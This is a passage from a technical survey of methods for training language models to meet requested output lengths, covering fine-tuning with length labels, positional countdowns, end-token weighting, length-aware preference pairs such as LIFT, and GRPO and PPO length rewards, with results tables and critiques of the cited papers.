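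The published code also passes the generator's token IDs directly to the guide, so the two models need the same vocabulary. The easiest approach is to build the guide from a smaller model in the same family, as Zhang and colleagues did. Even then, running the guide alongside the generator makes decoding about 1.9 times slower in their fastest reported setup.

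## Fine-tuning on examples with length labels

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights once, before use, whereas a length guide has to run alongside the generator for every answer it steers. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. To teach length control, the developer adds a length label to each pair.

### The basic recipe

During training, the model reads the prompt and the start of the answer, then predicts the next token. If it gives the correct token probability p, the loss for that token is −log p. Training averages this loss over all the tokens and adjusts the weights to lower it. Every answer ends with an end token, so the model also learns when to stop.

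A program can produce the labels by measuring existing answers. Suppose a dataset pairs the question "Why is the sky blue?" with the answer "Air scatters blue light more than red light." The program counts eight words and changes the prompt to "Why is the sky blue? Answer in exactly 8 words," leaving the answer unchanged. Because the label comes from the answer, it is always correct, and nobody has to write new text to a given length.

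To make the length label an upper bound, the program rounds the example's length up. Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting*, rounded the length of each news summary up to the next multiple of 50 characters, so the prompt for a 212-character summary allowed up to 250. Rounding down would give a lower bound.

Fine-tuning on examples with length labels gives only rough control. In *Precise Length Control in Large Language Models*, Butcher, O'Keefe and Titchener (2024) trained Mistral 7B on prompts such as "Answer the following question in 112 tokens". The trained model missed its targets for news summaries by 24.8 tokens on average. In *PositionID*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that this method barely helped Yi-6B-Chat, which missed word targets by 58.2 words before training and 57.9 after.

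### Spreading the targets

Existing datasets contain far more short answers than long ones. In Wang and colleagues' training set, the most common lengths were 1 to 24 words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) limited this imbalance in *Ruler* by sorting answers into nine length groups and using at most 20,000 from each. They reached the cap for answers of about 10, 30, 50, 80 and 150 words, but found only 2,317 of about 500 words and 497 of about 700.

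One way to cover a wide range of lengths is to use groups that double in width, such as 10 to 20 words, 20 to 40 and 40 to 80, with a similar number of examples in each. The long groups will probably need extra answers from another source. Truncating long answers to fill a short group doesn't work, because it teaches the model to stop before the answer is complete.

Each length group should also contain the same kinds of request. If every short answer is a fact and every long one is an essay, the model can learn to predict the length from the request instead of the label. Using several summaries of the same article at different lengths avoids this problem, because only the label differs between the inputs.

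The wording of the labels should vary too, since models can respond very differently to two phrasings of the same target length. Wang and colleagues used 24 templates written by GPT-4, with lengths given in words, sentences or paragraphs.

### Early labels for summarisation

Researchers used length labels well before chat models existed. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* trained one summariser that received the desired length at the start and another that received the remaining length at every step. *Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (Fan, Grangier and Auli, 2017) sorted summaries into length ranges and put a marker for each summary's range in front of its source article. *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length* (Takase and Okazaki, 2019) built the remaining length into the position encoding. Most of these systems needed training from scratch, but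 the methods below start from a pretrained model.

### A token for each length range

Ruler adds nine tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each of Li and colleagues' length groups. The training program puts the matching token at the start of each answer, so the eight-word answer about the sky would begin with the token for "about 10 words". When a user asks for a length, the program starts the reply with the matching token and the model continues from there. If the user names no length, the model generates the length token itself and then writes an answer to fit.

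Li and colleagues trained six base models, meaning models without a vendor's chat training, on 121,229 examples. They tested the models on 2,000 questions with random length targets. For targets up to 80 words, they accepted answers within 10 words of the target, and they allowed wider margins for longer targets. The table shows the share of accepted answers for two of the models and for the vendors' chat versions given a plain instruction.

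| Target | Llama-3-8B chat (%) | Llama-3-8B with Ruler (%) | Mistral-7B chat (%) | Mistral-7B with Ruler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 80 words | 34.6 | 77.3 | 20.3 | 70.2 |
| 150 to 500 words | 29.7 | 50.8 | 16.8 | 35.5 |
| 700 words or over 800 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 3.6 | 33.7 |

The average gain over all six models was 28 percentage points. The short targets are easier to meet than they look, since with a margin of 10 words, any answer of up to 20 words satisfies a request for 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain instruction met 61.7% of all the targets, while the best Ruler model met 55.8%.

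These figures can't show how much the new tokens contributed, because the Ruler models and the chat models differed in their training data as well as their labels. Training the same base models on the same answers, with the length written in ordinary words, would have isolated the effect of the tokens.

Training with the tokens did little harm to other abilities. Li and colleagues compared the models with versions fine-tuned without the tokens, and most benchmark scores changed only slightly. The largest drop was 5.4 points, for Yi-1.5-6B on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

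Ruler's design makes it poor at producing lengths between its nine groups. A 200-word request has to use the token for 150 or 300 words, and the training set has no answers between 155 and 295 words because the program dropped every answer that fitted no group. Rare lengths are a problem even when they have their own token. In a second test with a target of 700 words, only 15 to 24% of the answers from the six models were 600 to 800 words long.

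### Counts inside the answer

A model given a length label at the start must still keep count as it writes. PositionID adds the count to the training answers as text, as in "Air[1] scatters[2] blue[3] light[4]". Because readers don't want numbered text, Wang and colleagues trained Yi-6B-Chat in two modes. One system prompt asked for a numbered answer and another for a clean one, and in use the model received only the second. They expected practice at numbering to improve the clean answers.

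Training on 28,135 examples reduced the average error slightly, from 58.2 words to 53.8, but the error on paragraph counts rose from 5.9 to 6.8. On the same benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo without fine-tuning missed by 8.7 words with a plain instruction and by 4.8 when the prompt made it number every word. The gain from training was probably small because the clean mode removes the visible count that would have helped the model. Errors also grew with target length, and the training set had no answers above 1,000 words.

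A model fine-tuned with Hansel (Song, Lee and Ko, 2024) periodically writes a special token in its output to record how much of the target length remains. The software hides these tokens from the reader. With a marker every ten words, for example, a 40-word answer would contain markers for 40, 30, 20 and 10. This adds far fewer tokens than numbering every word. Hansel also includes steps to prevent abrupt endings.

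Song and colleagues fine-tuned four models this way and report lower errors than when the prompt stated the length, including at lengths absent from the training data. The result at new lengths is plausible because the same marker appears when ten words remain, whatever the target, so the end of a long answer looks much like the end of a short one.

Hansel still relies on the model to put its markers in the right places. If the model writes 13 words between two markers that should be ten words apart, every later marker is off by three. *DcLM* (Chen, Yu and Li, 2026) has an external word counter insert the markers instead. During training, the model reads the markers as context but doesn't learn to write them. Xiao and colleagues use the same idea when they fine-tune with counts after each sentence.

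### A countdown in the position encoding

Length-difference encoding supplies the count without adding any text. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Butcher and colleagues add a second list, which encodes how many tokens remain. If i tokens remain and the embedding has d numbers, the entries in positions 2k and 2k + 1 of the second list are:

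sin(i / 10000^(2k/d)) and cos(i / 10000^(2k/d))

Each pair of entries works like a clock hand that turns quickly for small k and more slowly for larger k, and together the pairs identify the number of tokens left. For a 100-token answer, the first token gets the list for 100, the next gets the list for 99, and the last gets the list for 1. Butcher and colleagues scale the lists to be about as large as the embeddings. When the model generates text, the operator chooses the starting number and the program counts down from it.

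Researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 110,000 examples using a single graphics card. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each model then summarised news articles to set lengths. The average error was 2.8 tokens for Mistral and 2.4 for Llama, about a tenth of Mistral's error when the target length was given in its prompt. The summaries were equally close in meaning to reference summaries by GPT-3.5.

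This accuracy comes with less flexibility. The trained models did badly on some question-answering benchmarks unless the test software also supplied a countdown, so every request may need a target length. The countdown is also in tokens, so it controls word count only approximately.

An exact countdown can also force the model to pad. Butcher and colleagues give the example of a question that the accompanying text can't answer. With a target of 10 tokens, the model replied that there was no answer, but with a target of 90, it made the same point several times. *Improving Citation Text Generation* (2024) shows the opposite problem in sentences that describe cited papers. With 20 tokens, the model wrote only that a paper had improved the state of the art, while 30 tokens left room to name the paper's contribution.

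An upper bound is more useful in these cases, and Butcher and colleagues adapted the method to provide one. They added a random number to the countdown in each training example, so the answer often ended before the countdown did. The random numbers were tiny at first and grew during training. The resulting model used most of the allowed length when the limit was low and tended to stop earlier when it was high.

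### Encoding progress as a fraction

A countdown can fail when it starts from a number the model never saw in training. Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Progress Ratio Embeddings* with BART, a 400-million-parameter model that they trained to summarise news. Their alternative encodes the fraction of the target length already written, which is r = t/l at token t of an answer with target length l. The entries of the added list are sines and cosines of r·M·x, where M is a constant and x rises from 0 to nearly 1 along the list, so the list traces a wave that oscillates faster as the answer approaches its target length.

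Halfway through an answer, the wave is the same for a target of 60 tokens as for one of 800. This halfway wave therefore appears many times in training, even if no training example ever has 400 tokens left. Botcazou and colleagues also add a little random noise to r during training, so the model doesn't depend on the particular fractions in its examples.

They compared this with the countdown and with an earlier encoding by Takase and Okazaki, which also uses a ratio but gives different values for different target lengths. The table shows the average error in tokens.

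| Target length in tokens | Countdown | Takase and Okazaki's ratio | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference summary | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 300 to 325 | 11.8 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| 500 to 525 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 3.5 |
| 700 to 725 | 165.1 | 84.7 | 11.8 |
| 925 to 950 | 329.4 | 105.8 | 9.5 |

Reference summaries of more than 300 tokens were rare in the training data. The countdown failed at those lengths, while the progress ratio kept outputs within about 2% of the target. Its error still grew somewhat, perhaps because each token changes the ratio less in a long answer, making the exact stopping point harder to detect.

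The results may not carry over to current language models. BART is an encoder-decoder model, with one part that reads the article and another that writes the summary, while most current models use one part for both. Results also varied between encoder-decoder models. On the same news dataset, T5-Large missed the reference length by an average of 7.9 tokens, compared with 0.5 for BART. Botcazou and colleagues measured summary quality only at reference lengths, so a 900-token summary could have the right length and still be poor.

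### Extra weight on the end token

The methods so far give the model more information about length. Stergiadis and colleagues, who work at Booking.com, instead make the stopping point count for more in training. A 60-token answer has one end token, which contributes a sixtieth of the average loss. Stergiadis and colleagues multiply the loss for that token by a weight W. For an answer of N tokens, the new loss is:

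(loss on the other tokens + W · loss on the end token) / (N + W − 1)

With W = 10, the end token's share of the weight in a 60-token answer rises from 1.7% to 14.5%. Because the extra weight applies only where the training answer ends, it increases the penalty for running past that point but not for stopping early, which suits an upper bound on length.

In the simplest test, the limit was always 250 characters. Stergiadis and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 news summaries within this limit, then counted how many of 500 new summaries exceeded it. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference.

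| Weight | Llama-2-7B too long (%) | Llama-2-7B ROUGE-2 | T5-base too long (%) | T5-base ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 17.3 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 15.4 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 2.2 | 14.3 |

A weight of 10 prevented about three quarters of Llama's violations with little loss of quality. Larger weights prevented nearly all of the rest but made the summaries worse. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 didn't leave more of Llama's summaries unfinished. At both weights, 4.6% of them ended without punctuation, compared with 11.6% when a program cut the text at 250 characters.

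Training only on summaries that fit the limit brought violations below 10% (first row of the table), while GPT-4o, with the limit in its prompt, exceeded it 76.8% of the time. A developer with one fixed limit can therefore get most of the benefit by removing long answers from the training data. This also works on hosted fine-tuning services.

A model trained this way handles only one limit, so a different limit requires retraining. Stergiadis and colleagues also combined the weight with limits of 50 to 800 characters written in the prompt. On the same news dataset, a weight of 10 cut Llama's violations from 21.0% to 12.4% and T5's from 37.2% to 18.6%. On a second dataset, violations rose slightly for both models. Stergiadis and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned to stop early from the many very short summaries in that dataset.

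### Why the gains may not carry over

Supervised fine-tuning never scores answers that the model writes itself. Suppose a model tends to write 260 words when asked for 200. Fine-tuning trains it to predict each token of a 200-word answer with a correct length label. Because the model never generates its own 260-word answer during this training, the loss doesn't penalize the 60 extra words.

Averaging the loss over tokens creates another problem. If a batch contains one answer of 20 tokens and another of 2,000, the long answer supplies 99% of the loss, most of which reflects word choice rather than length. The short answer has very little influence, even though its label may be harder to follow. Averaging within each answer before averaging across the batch would give the two equal weight.

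*LARFT* suggests both problems as reasons why supervised methods did badly in its experiments, but doesn't test either explanation. These problems can't fully explain the poor results, because Butcher and colleagues also used only correct examples and an ordinary loss, and their models missed the target length by less than three tokens. Their models probably did better because a program does the counting for them. When the input shows that one token remains, correct examples are enough to teach a model when to stop, whereas a model with only a number in its prompt also has to learn to count.

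The experiments in *LARFT* also cast doubt on the gains reported for Ruler and PositionID, because models trained with either method mostly followed length instructions worse than the same models without training. *LARFT* proposes a competing method, so its researchers had less reason to tune these two carefully, but the setups also differ in ways that could explain much of the gap:

- **Starting point.** Li and colleagues trained base models and compared them with vendors' chat models. *LARFT* started from chat models and compared them with themselves, so the extra training could damage skills that they already had.
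- **Room for improvement.** Yi-6B-Chat missed by 58 words on Wang and colleagues' benchmark before training. The untrained models in *LARFT* missed by only 12 to 29 words on the same benchmark.
- **Range of lengths.** The training set in *LARFT* has 8,732 examples with targets from 10 to 4,000 words, far fewer than either original method used and over a much wider range. With Ruler's original tokens, requests for 1,000 and 4,000 words would both get the token for "over 800".

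*LARFT* didn't test length-difference encoding or the progress ratio, so its results say little about methods in which a program keeps the count.

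## Preference pairs that depend on the requested length

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model only good answers to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of a better answer (the winner) and a worse one (the loser), so a developer can mark an answer as worse because it is too long for the request. Ordinary preference pairs tend to make models write more. To teach a model to follow a length limit, the developer can put the limit in the prompt and choose the winner based on that limit.

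### How preference training works

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred ones higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly without changing too much from its original version.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model. It keeps an unchanged copy of the starting model, called the reference. For a prompt x, a winner w and a loser l, the loss is:

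−log σ(β · [log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the winner's log-probability by 5 and lowers the loser's by 5, the bracket is 10, the number inside σ is 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

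### Why ordinary pairs make answers longer

Human and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) examined three preference datasets. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (questions with human judgments), 59.6% in a set of technical answers ranked by votes, and 63.1% in RLCD (machine-generated conversations).

Reward models trained on this data strongly favoured longer answers. For WebGPT, the correlation between length and score across several answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Reinforcement learning with that reward model increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens.

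Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the normal reward. On the other two datasets, the length-only model did one point better.

Balancing the data didn't reliably solve the problem. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until long and short answers won about equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

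DPO has the same problem even though it uses no separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a model on conversations in which the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected answers 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as either.

They traced this to answers unlike those in the training data. DPO's log-ratio, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward, which had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers. On answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variation. The training pairs contained few very long answers, so training did little to correct the model once it started writing such answers.

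The loss may also contribute. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so many small changes can add up to a large reward for a long answer. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, therefore divides each sum by the number of tokens in the answer.

### Discouraging length whatever the request

Several methods try to remove this bias without looking at the length a user asked for. Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO adds one term to the number inside σ:

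α · (winner's length − loser's length)

The term is positive when the winner is longer. This lowers the loss on the pair, as if the model had already partly learned the preference, so training on the pair changes the model less. With α = 0.01, a 180-token winner and a 90-token loser, the term is 0.9, which lowers the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.29. If the 90-token answer is the winner, the weight rises to 0.71.

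*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* mentions having to reverse the sign of this term. The plus sign above follows from Park and colleagues' derivation, and a minus sign would favour long winners, so the reversal may apply to an earlier printing or a different definition. It is worth checking that outputs get shorter as α rises.

The extra term kept the average length of Park and colleagues' models much closer to its value before DPO. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short if β is large, but this limits other improvements. At equal average length, the regularised models' win rates were close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries.

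SimPO, another preference method, drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents this averaging as a direct remedy for length bias, but it doesn't always shorten answers. In *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025), SimPO's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were 15 to 30% longer than DPO's in three of four setups.

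Li and colleagues' method, LMPO, also averages log-probability over tokens, but it requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a margin that varies from pair to pair. The margin is larger when the model still assigns the preferred answer a low probability, and a length adjustment treats short preferred answers as less likely than they are. For example, if answers of 180 and 90 tokens both have an average log-probability of −0.5, the margin before a final rescaling is about 0.31 when the longer answer is preferred and 0.53 when the shorter one is. Training therefore pushes harder to separate the two answers when the shorter one is preferred.

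LMPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 12 to 25% shorter than SimPO's in three setups and about the same length in the fourth. Giving the margin 20 times as much weight shortened LMPO's answers by 23% and left the win rate at about 15%. But on a second benchmark, one LMPO model's answers were 27% longer than its SimPO counterpart's. Li and colleagues attribute this to a tokenizer fault, but removing the length adjustment from that model made its answers shorter, so the adjustment may not always work as intended.

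*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO calculates an answer's likelihood and reports outputs 10 to 40% shorter.

The simplest approach is to always prefer the shorter answer. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled two solutions to each maths problem from small reasoning models and trained the models with SimPO to prefer the shorter one, even if it was wrong, so they needed no answer key. Average length fell by about 30 to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a significant drop.

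Much of the reduction in length came from wrong answers, which initially averaged over 6,000 tokens on the MATH dataset, compared with fewer than 3,000 for correct ones. Correct answers became 10 to 25% shorter. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) reports reductions of 33% and 37% from ordinary DPO on two tests.

These methods can all save tokens, but none trains a model to write 50 words for one user and 300 for the next.

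### Letting the limit decide the winner

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* introduced length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), which adds a maximum length to the prompt and swaps the preferred and rejected answers if the preferred one exceeds it. A program first drops every pair whose answers differ by fewer than ten words, then makes two new pairs from each remaining pair.

Suppose people preferred a 180-word answer to a 90-word one. In the first new pair, the program sets the limit at 190 words, ten more than the longer answer has. Both answers fit, so the 180-word answer still wins. In the second, it picks a random limit between the two lengths, such as 120. The 180-word answer is now too long, so the 90-word answer wins.

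Both pairs contain the same two answers, so a model can't rank both correctly through a general preference for long or short text. It has to use the word limit. But if people already preferred the 90-word answer before a limit was added, that answer wins under both limits.

The researchers started with 3,200 pairs of human-written answers. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to the original and new pairs together, so the model also learned from prompts without a length limit. The same data would work on a hosted service that accepts preference pairs.

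The paper's count of reversed pairs seems to be wrong. After dropping 223 pairs, the program produced 5,954 new pairs from the remaining 2,977, as reported. The longer answer had won in 1,894 of the remaining pairs and the shorter one in 1,083. The paper gives 1,083 as the number of reversals, but the rule reverses a pair only when the longer answer had won, which implies 1,894. The paper's count would be right if it had swapped the labels "longer" and "shorter", but then people would have preferred the shorter answer in most pairs, contrary to the usual bias toward longer answers. With 1,894 reversals, 32% of the new pairs are reversed instead of 18%.

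By the same rule, the shorter answer is preferred in 68% of the new pairs. A model could therefore reduce violations somewhat by writing less whenever the prompt includes a limit, regardless of its value.

### Results with upper bounds

The table shows results on AlpacaEval-LI, where each prompt has its own word limit. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one that fits the limit, and any answer over the limit loses automatically.

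| Model | Training | Over the limit (%) | Wins (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | DPO | 65.8 | 4.6 | 216 |
| Llama-2-70B | Length-regularised DPO | 45.0 | 7.7 | 178 |
| Llama-2-70B | LIFT | 7.1 | 13.6 | 151 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 135 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | LIFT | 2.7 | 14.2 | 140 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 58.1 | 5.0 | 202 |
| Llama-3-8B | LIFT | 6.1 | 11.1 | 153 |
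| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 7.1 | 25.1 | 143 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LIFT | 3.1 | 25.6 | 161 |

LIFT greatly reduced length-limit violations for the two base models. The two chat models improved less because they already followed most limits. Their responses also averaged slightly more words after LIFT than after DPO, so shorter output overall can't explain their improvement.

The researchers then shrank the limits step by step to a tenth of their original size, which put nearly all of them below 50 words. Most limits in training had been between 50 and 300 words. Llama-2-70B trained with LIFT still exceeded fewer than 10% of the shortened limits. With ordinary DPO, its violation rate rose to almost 100%, and the rate rose similarly with length-regularised DPO.

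The higher win rates mostly reflect fewer automatic losses. Among answers within the limit, Llama-2-70B won about 13.5% of comparisons after DPO and 14.6% after LIFT, while Llama-3-8B won about 11.9% and 11.8%. This comparison is rough, because the DPO models may have stayed within the limit mainly on easier prompts, but it doesn't suggest that LIFT made the writing much better or worse.

The preference stage was essential. Llama-2-70B-Chat exceeded the length limit 28.2% of the time before this training, 50.5% after supervised fine-tuning on examples with length limits, and then 2.7% after DPO. This fits the argument that imitation alone doesn't penalise a model for running over. But people wrote LIFT's losing answers, so a model can apparently learn from overlong answers it didn't write.

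On benchmarks without length limits, LIFT and DPO gave similar results. MT-Bench scores, which go up to 10, differed by at most 0.13. On AlpacaEval 2, using LIFT instead of DPO changed three models' win rates by at most 1.3 points but lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 25.8% to 22.7%. That model's answers also got shorter, and its win rate corrected for length barely changed. Llama-2-70B-Chat's corrected rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5% even though its answers got longer, so the paper's conclusion that performance doesn't suffer is a little too strong.

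### Lower bounds, other wordings and exact targets

The original 2024 experiments used only upper bounds, all worded the same way. The version published in 2025 also applies LIFT to lower bounds. After LIFT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell short of the minimum in 3.2% of its answers, compared with 19.8% after ordinary DPO. On 36 minimums with more natural wording from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, misses fell from 11 (30.6%) to 7 (19.4%).

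IFEval also has 22 instructions that set a maximum number of words. Llama-3-8B exceeded the limit on 63.6% of them after DPO and 16.7% after LIFT, so training on one wording helped with others. For the Instruct version, the rate fell only from 31.8% to 25.8%, a difference of little more than one instruction. Both models also got better at staying within a maximum number of sentences, although their training included no sentence limits.

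In another test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school maths problems with length limits between 10% and 90% of the reference solution's length. After LIFT, it never exceeded a limit. The paper doesn't report how many answers were correct, and a limit of 10% of the reference length leaves little room for a solution.

None of these experiments covers exact targets or ranges such as 100 to 300 words. LIFT also doesn't train a model to get close to an upper bound. One trained model wrote 12 words for a limit of 20 and 70 for a limit of 80.

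A developer could adapt the method by preferring whichever answer is closer to the target length. Of the 90- and 180-word answers, the 90-word answer would win for a target of 100 words and the 180-word answer for a target of 170. Such pairs would teach only rough control unless many of them contained two answers of similar length.

### A test with changed word ranges

Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, used preference pairs to train models to write within a requested word range. The models were three sizes of Qwen3-VL, which reads images and text, and their task was to describe a photograph in one sentence. Each request specified vocabulary, grammar and a length of either 10 to 14 or 20 to 24 words.

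The models were first trained on descriptions from a larger model that met all the rules. DPO then trained each model on pairs of its own descriptions, where the preferred one met every rule and the rejected one broke exactly one. Of the rejected descriptions that broke the length rule, half were too short and half were too long.

On new photographs with the same kinds of request, the smallest model met all the requirements 24.5% of the time with prompting alone, 48.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 48.8% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning may have worked better here than in the LIFT experiments because the model had only two narrow ranges to learn, while LIFT's limits varied from prompt to prompt.

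Nishida and Ishiguro then asked the same models for 15 to 20 or 30 to 40 words and allowed several sentences. The table shows how often each model stayed within the new ranges, and its median length after DPO.

| Model size | Prompt only (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After DPO (%) | Median for 15–20 words | Median for 30–40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 67.1 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 18 | 34 |
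| 8 billion | 56.5 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 20 | 34 |
| 32 billion | 6.9 | 20.9 | 16.6 | 25 | 43 |

The largest model had come within two words of the original ranges 97% of the time, but it exceeded the new ranges in 83% of its descriptions. It still wrote more when asked for more, so it had learned to distinguish short requests from long ones but not to follow the numbers. The smallest model adapted much better. DPO improved length control only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

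This is a weak test of preference pairs in general. The new requests also changed the grammar rules and the number of sentences, so the ranges may not be the only cause of the failures. The largest model had just 426 pairs for DPO. A third of them concerned length, and in half of those the rejected response was too long, which leaves about 71 examples of writing too much. LIFT used thousands of pairs with random limits, which may make it easier for a model to learn what the number in a limit means.

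A simple program fixed much of the overshoot by ending each description at the first full sentence that satisfied the minimum word count and the requested number of sentences. With the program, the share of descriptions that met the vocabulary, grammar and length rules rose from 10.5% to 37.3% for the trained version of the largest model and from 4.8% to 35.0% for the untrained version, so training added little at that size. Training still helped the smallest model, which reached 40.0% with training and 18.6% without.

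In a check of the largest model's descriptions, stopping early also reduced coverage of the important facts in each photograph by 4.8 points. The program produced identical text whether it stopped the model during generation or trimmed the finished description, so a developer could also use it to trim a closed model's output.

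## Reinforcement learning towards a requested length

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, it writes new answers throughout training, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. This approach suits length control because a program can score every output instantly, without a reference answer or human judge. The model also learns from its own outputs that miss the requested length, which it never sees in supervised fine-tuning.

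*LARFT* counts "well-known" as one word when it calculates rewards, but LIFEBench, one of the benchmarks it uses for testing, does not. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore miss some exact targets on LIFEBench.

### One update with GRPO

Most recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same prompt. *LARFT* samples four and scores each with this formula:

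reward = max(0, 1 − |length − target| / target)

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage. For a target of 200 words, the average reward in this example is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.21:

| Output length | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 190 words | 0.95 | 1.03 |
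| 230 words | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 320 words | 0.40 | −1.63 |

The update makes every token of the 190-word output more likely and every token of the 320-word output less likely, while the 150-word output has almost no effect. To keep the changes small, clipping removes the benefit of changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one round of updates, and most versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

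GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each output's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory, as *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Because advantages are relative, a bad output can get a large advantage. If the four outputs have 390, 420, 500 and 600 words, the 390-word output gets a reward of 0.05 while the others get 0, so its advantage is 1.73. If all four exceed 400 words, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. This is more likely with short targets, since any output over 20 words gets no reward when the request is for 10.

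### PPO and four kinds of instruction

Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO before GRPO existed. They first fine-tuned three small GPT-2 models on news summaries with length instructions, then rewarded them for following new instructions with targets of 50 to 150 tokens. The reward drops by 1 for each token by which a summary misses the requested length, and any summary that satisfies a requested bound or range gets the maximum of 0.

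The reward depends on the length the user requested, so Jie and colleagues trained a small language model to extract the minimum and maximum length from requests phrased in many ways. The model did this almost perfectly.

The table shows the average error, in tokens, of the smallest GPT-2 model on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the last two columns, a program generated eight summaries and kept the one with the highest reward.

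| Instruction | Fine-tuned | With PPO | Fine-tuned, best of eight | PPO, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 26.1 | 13.6 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| Less than | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| More than | 41.9 | 13.8 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Between | 5.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

PPO helped most with lower bounds. The reference summaries average 71 tokens and the targets about 100, so a model that imitates the references usually writes too little. The true gain may be smaller than it appears in the table. The four PPO errors in the table average 8.1 tokens, but the paper's overall result for the same model is 14.3, perhaps because the researchers chose a separate saved version of the model for each instruction type.

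Across three model sizes and two news datasets, choosing the best of eight summaries from the fine-tuned model gave a lower overall error than PPO in five of six cases. Combining the two methods gave the lowest overall error in all six. PPO's advantage is that it needs only one summary per request after training.

Jie and colleagues also tried learned reward models in place of the program. With exact targets only, PPO cut the error from 11.9 tokens to 7.4 with the program's rewards, but only to just over 9 with either learned model. Approximating a count that a program can make exactly therefore made length control less accurate here.

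The training carried over to new phrasings. When the researchers held back 30% of their prompt templates, the error was 9.6 tokens on the unseen templates and 8.9 on the familiar ones, compared with 14.7 before PPO. Training may carry over less well to new kinds of requirement, since *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of checkable constraints.

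### The shape of the reward

Under Jie and colleagues' reward, a 30-word summary earns as much as a 95-word one when the limit is 100. In the conference proceedings *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems*, Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025) tested whether a different reward would bring outputs closer to the limit. They trained two models of about a billion parameters with GRPO, changing only the reward:

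- The binary reward is 1 if the output satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise.
- The plateau reward is the one that Jie and colleagues used.
- The linear proximity reward also subtracts half a point for each word by which a valid output is more than 10% below an upper bound or above a lower bound.
- The exponential proximity reward turns the same penalties into a number between 0 and 1, using e^(−0.01 × penalty).

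The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on English news summaries. The first column of figures shows the average error on exact targets, and the others show the share of outputs that satisfied each instruction. "About" allows a 10% margin.

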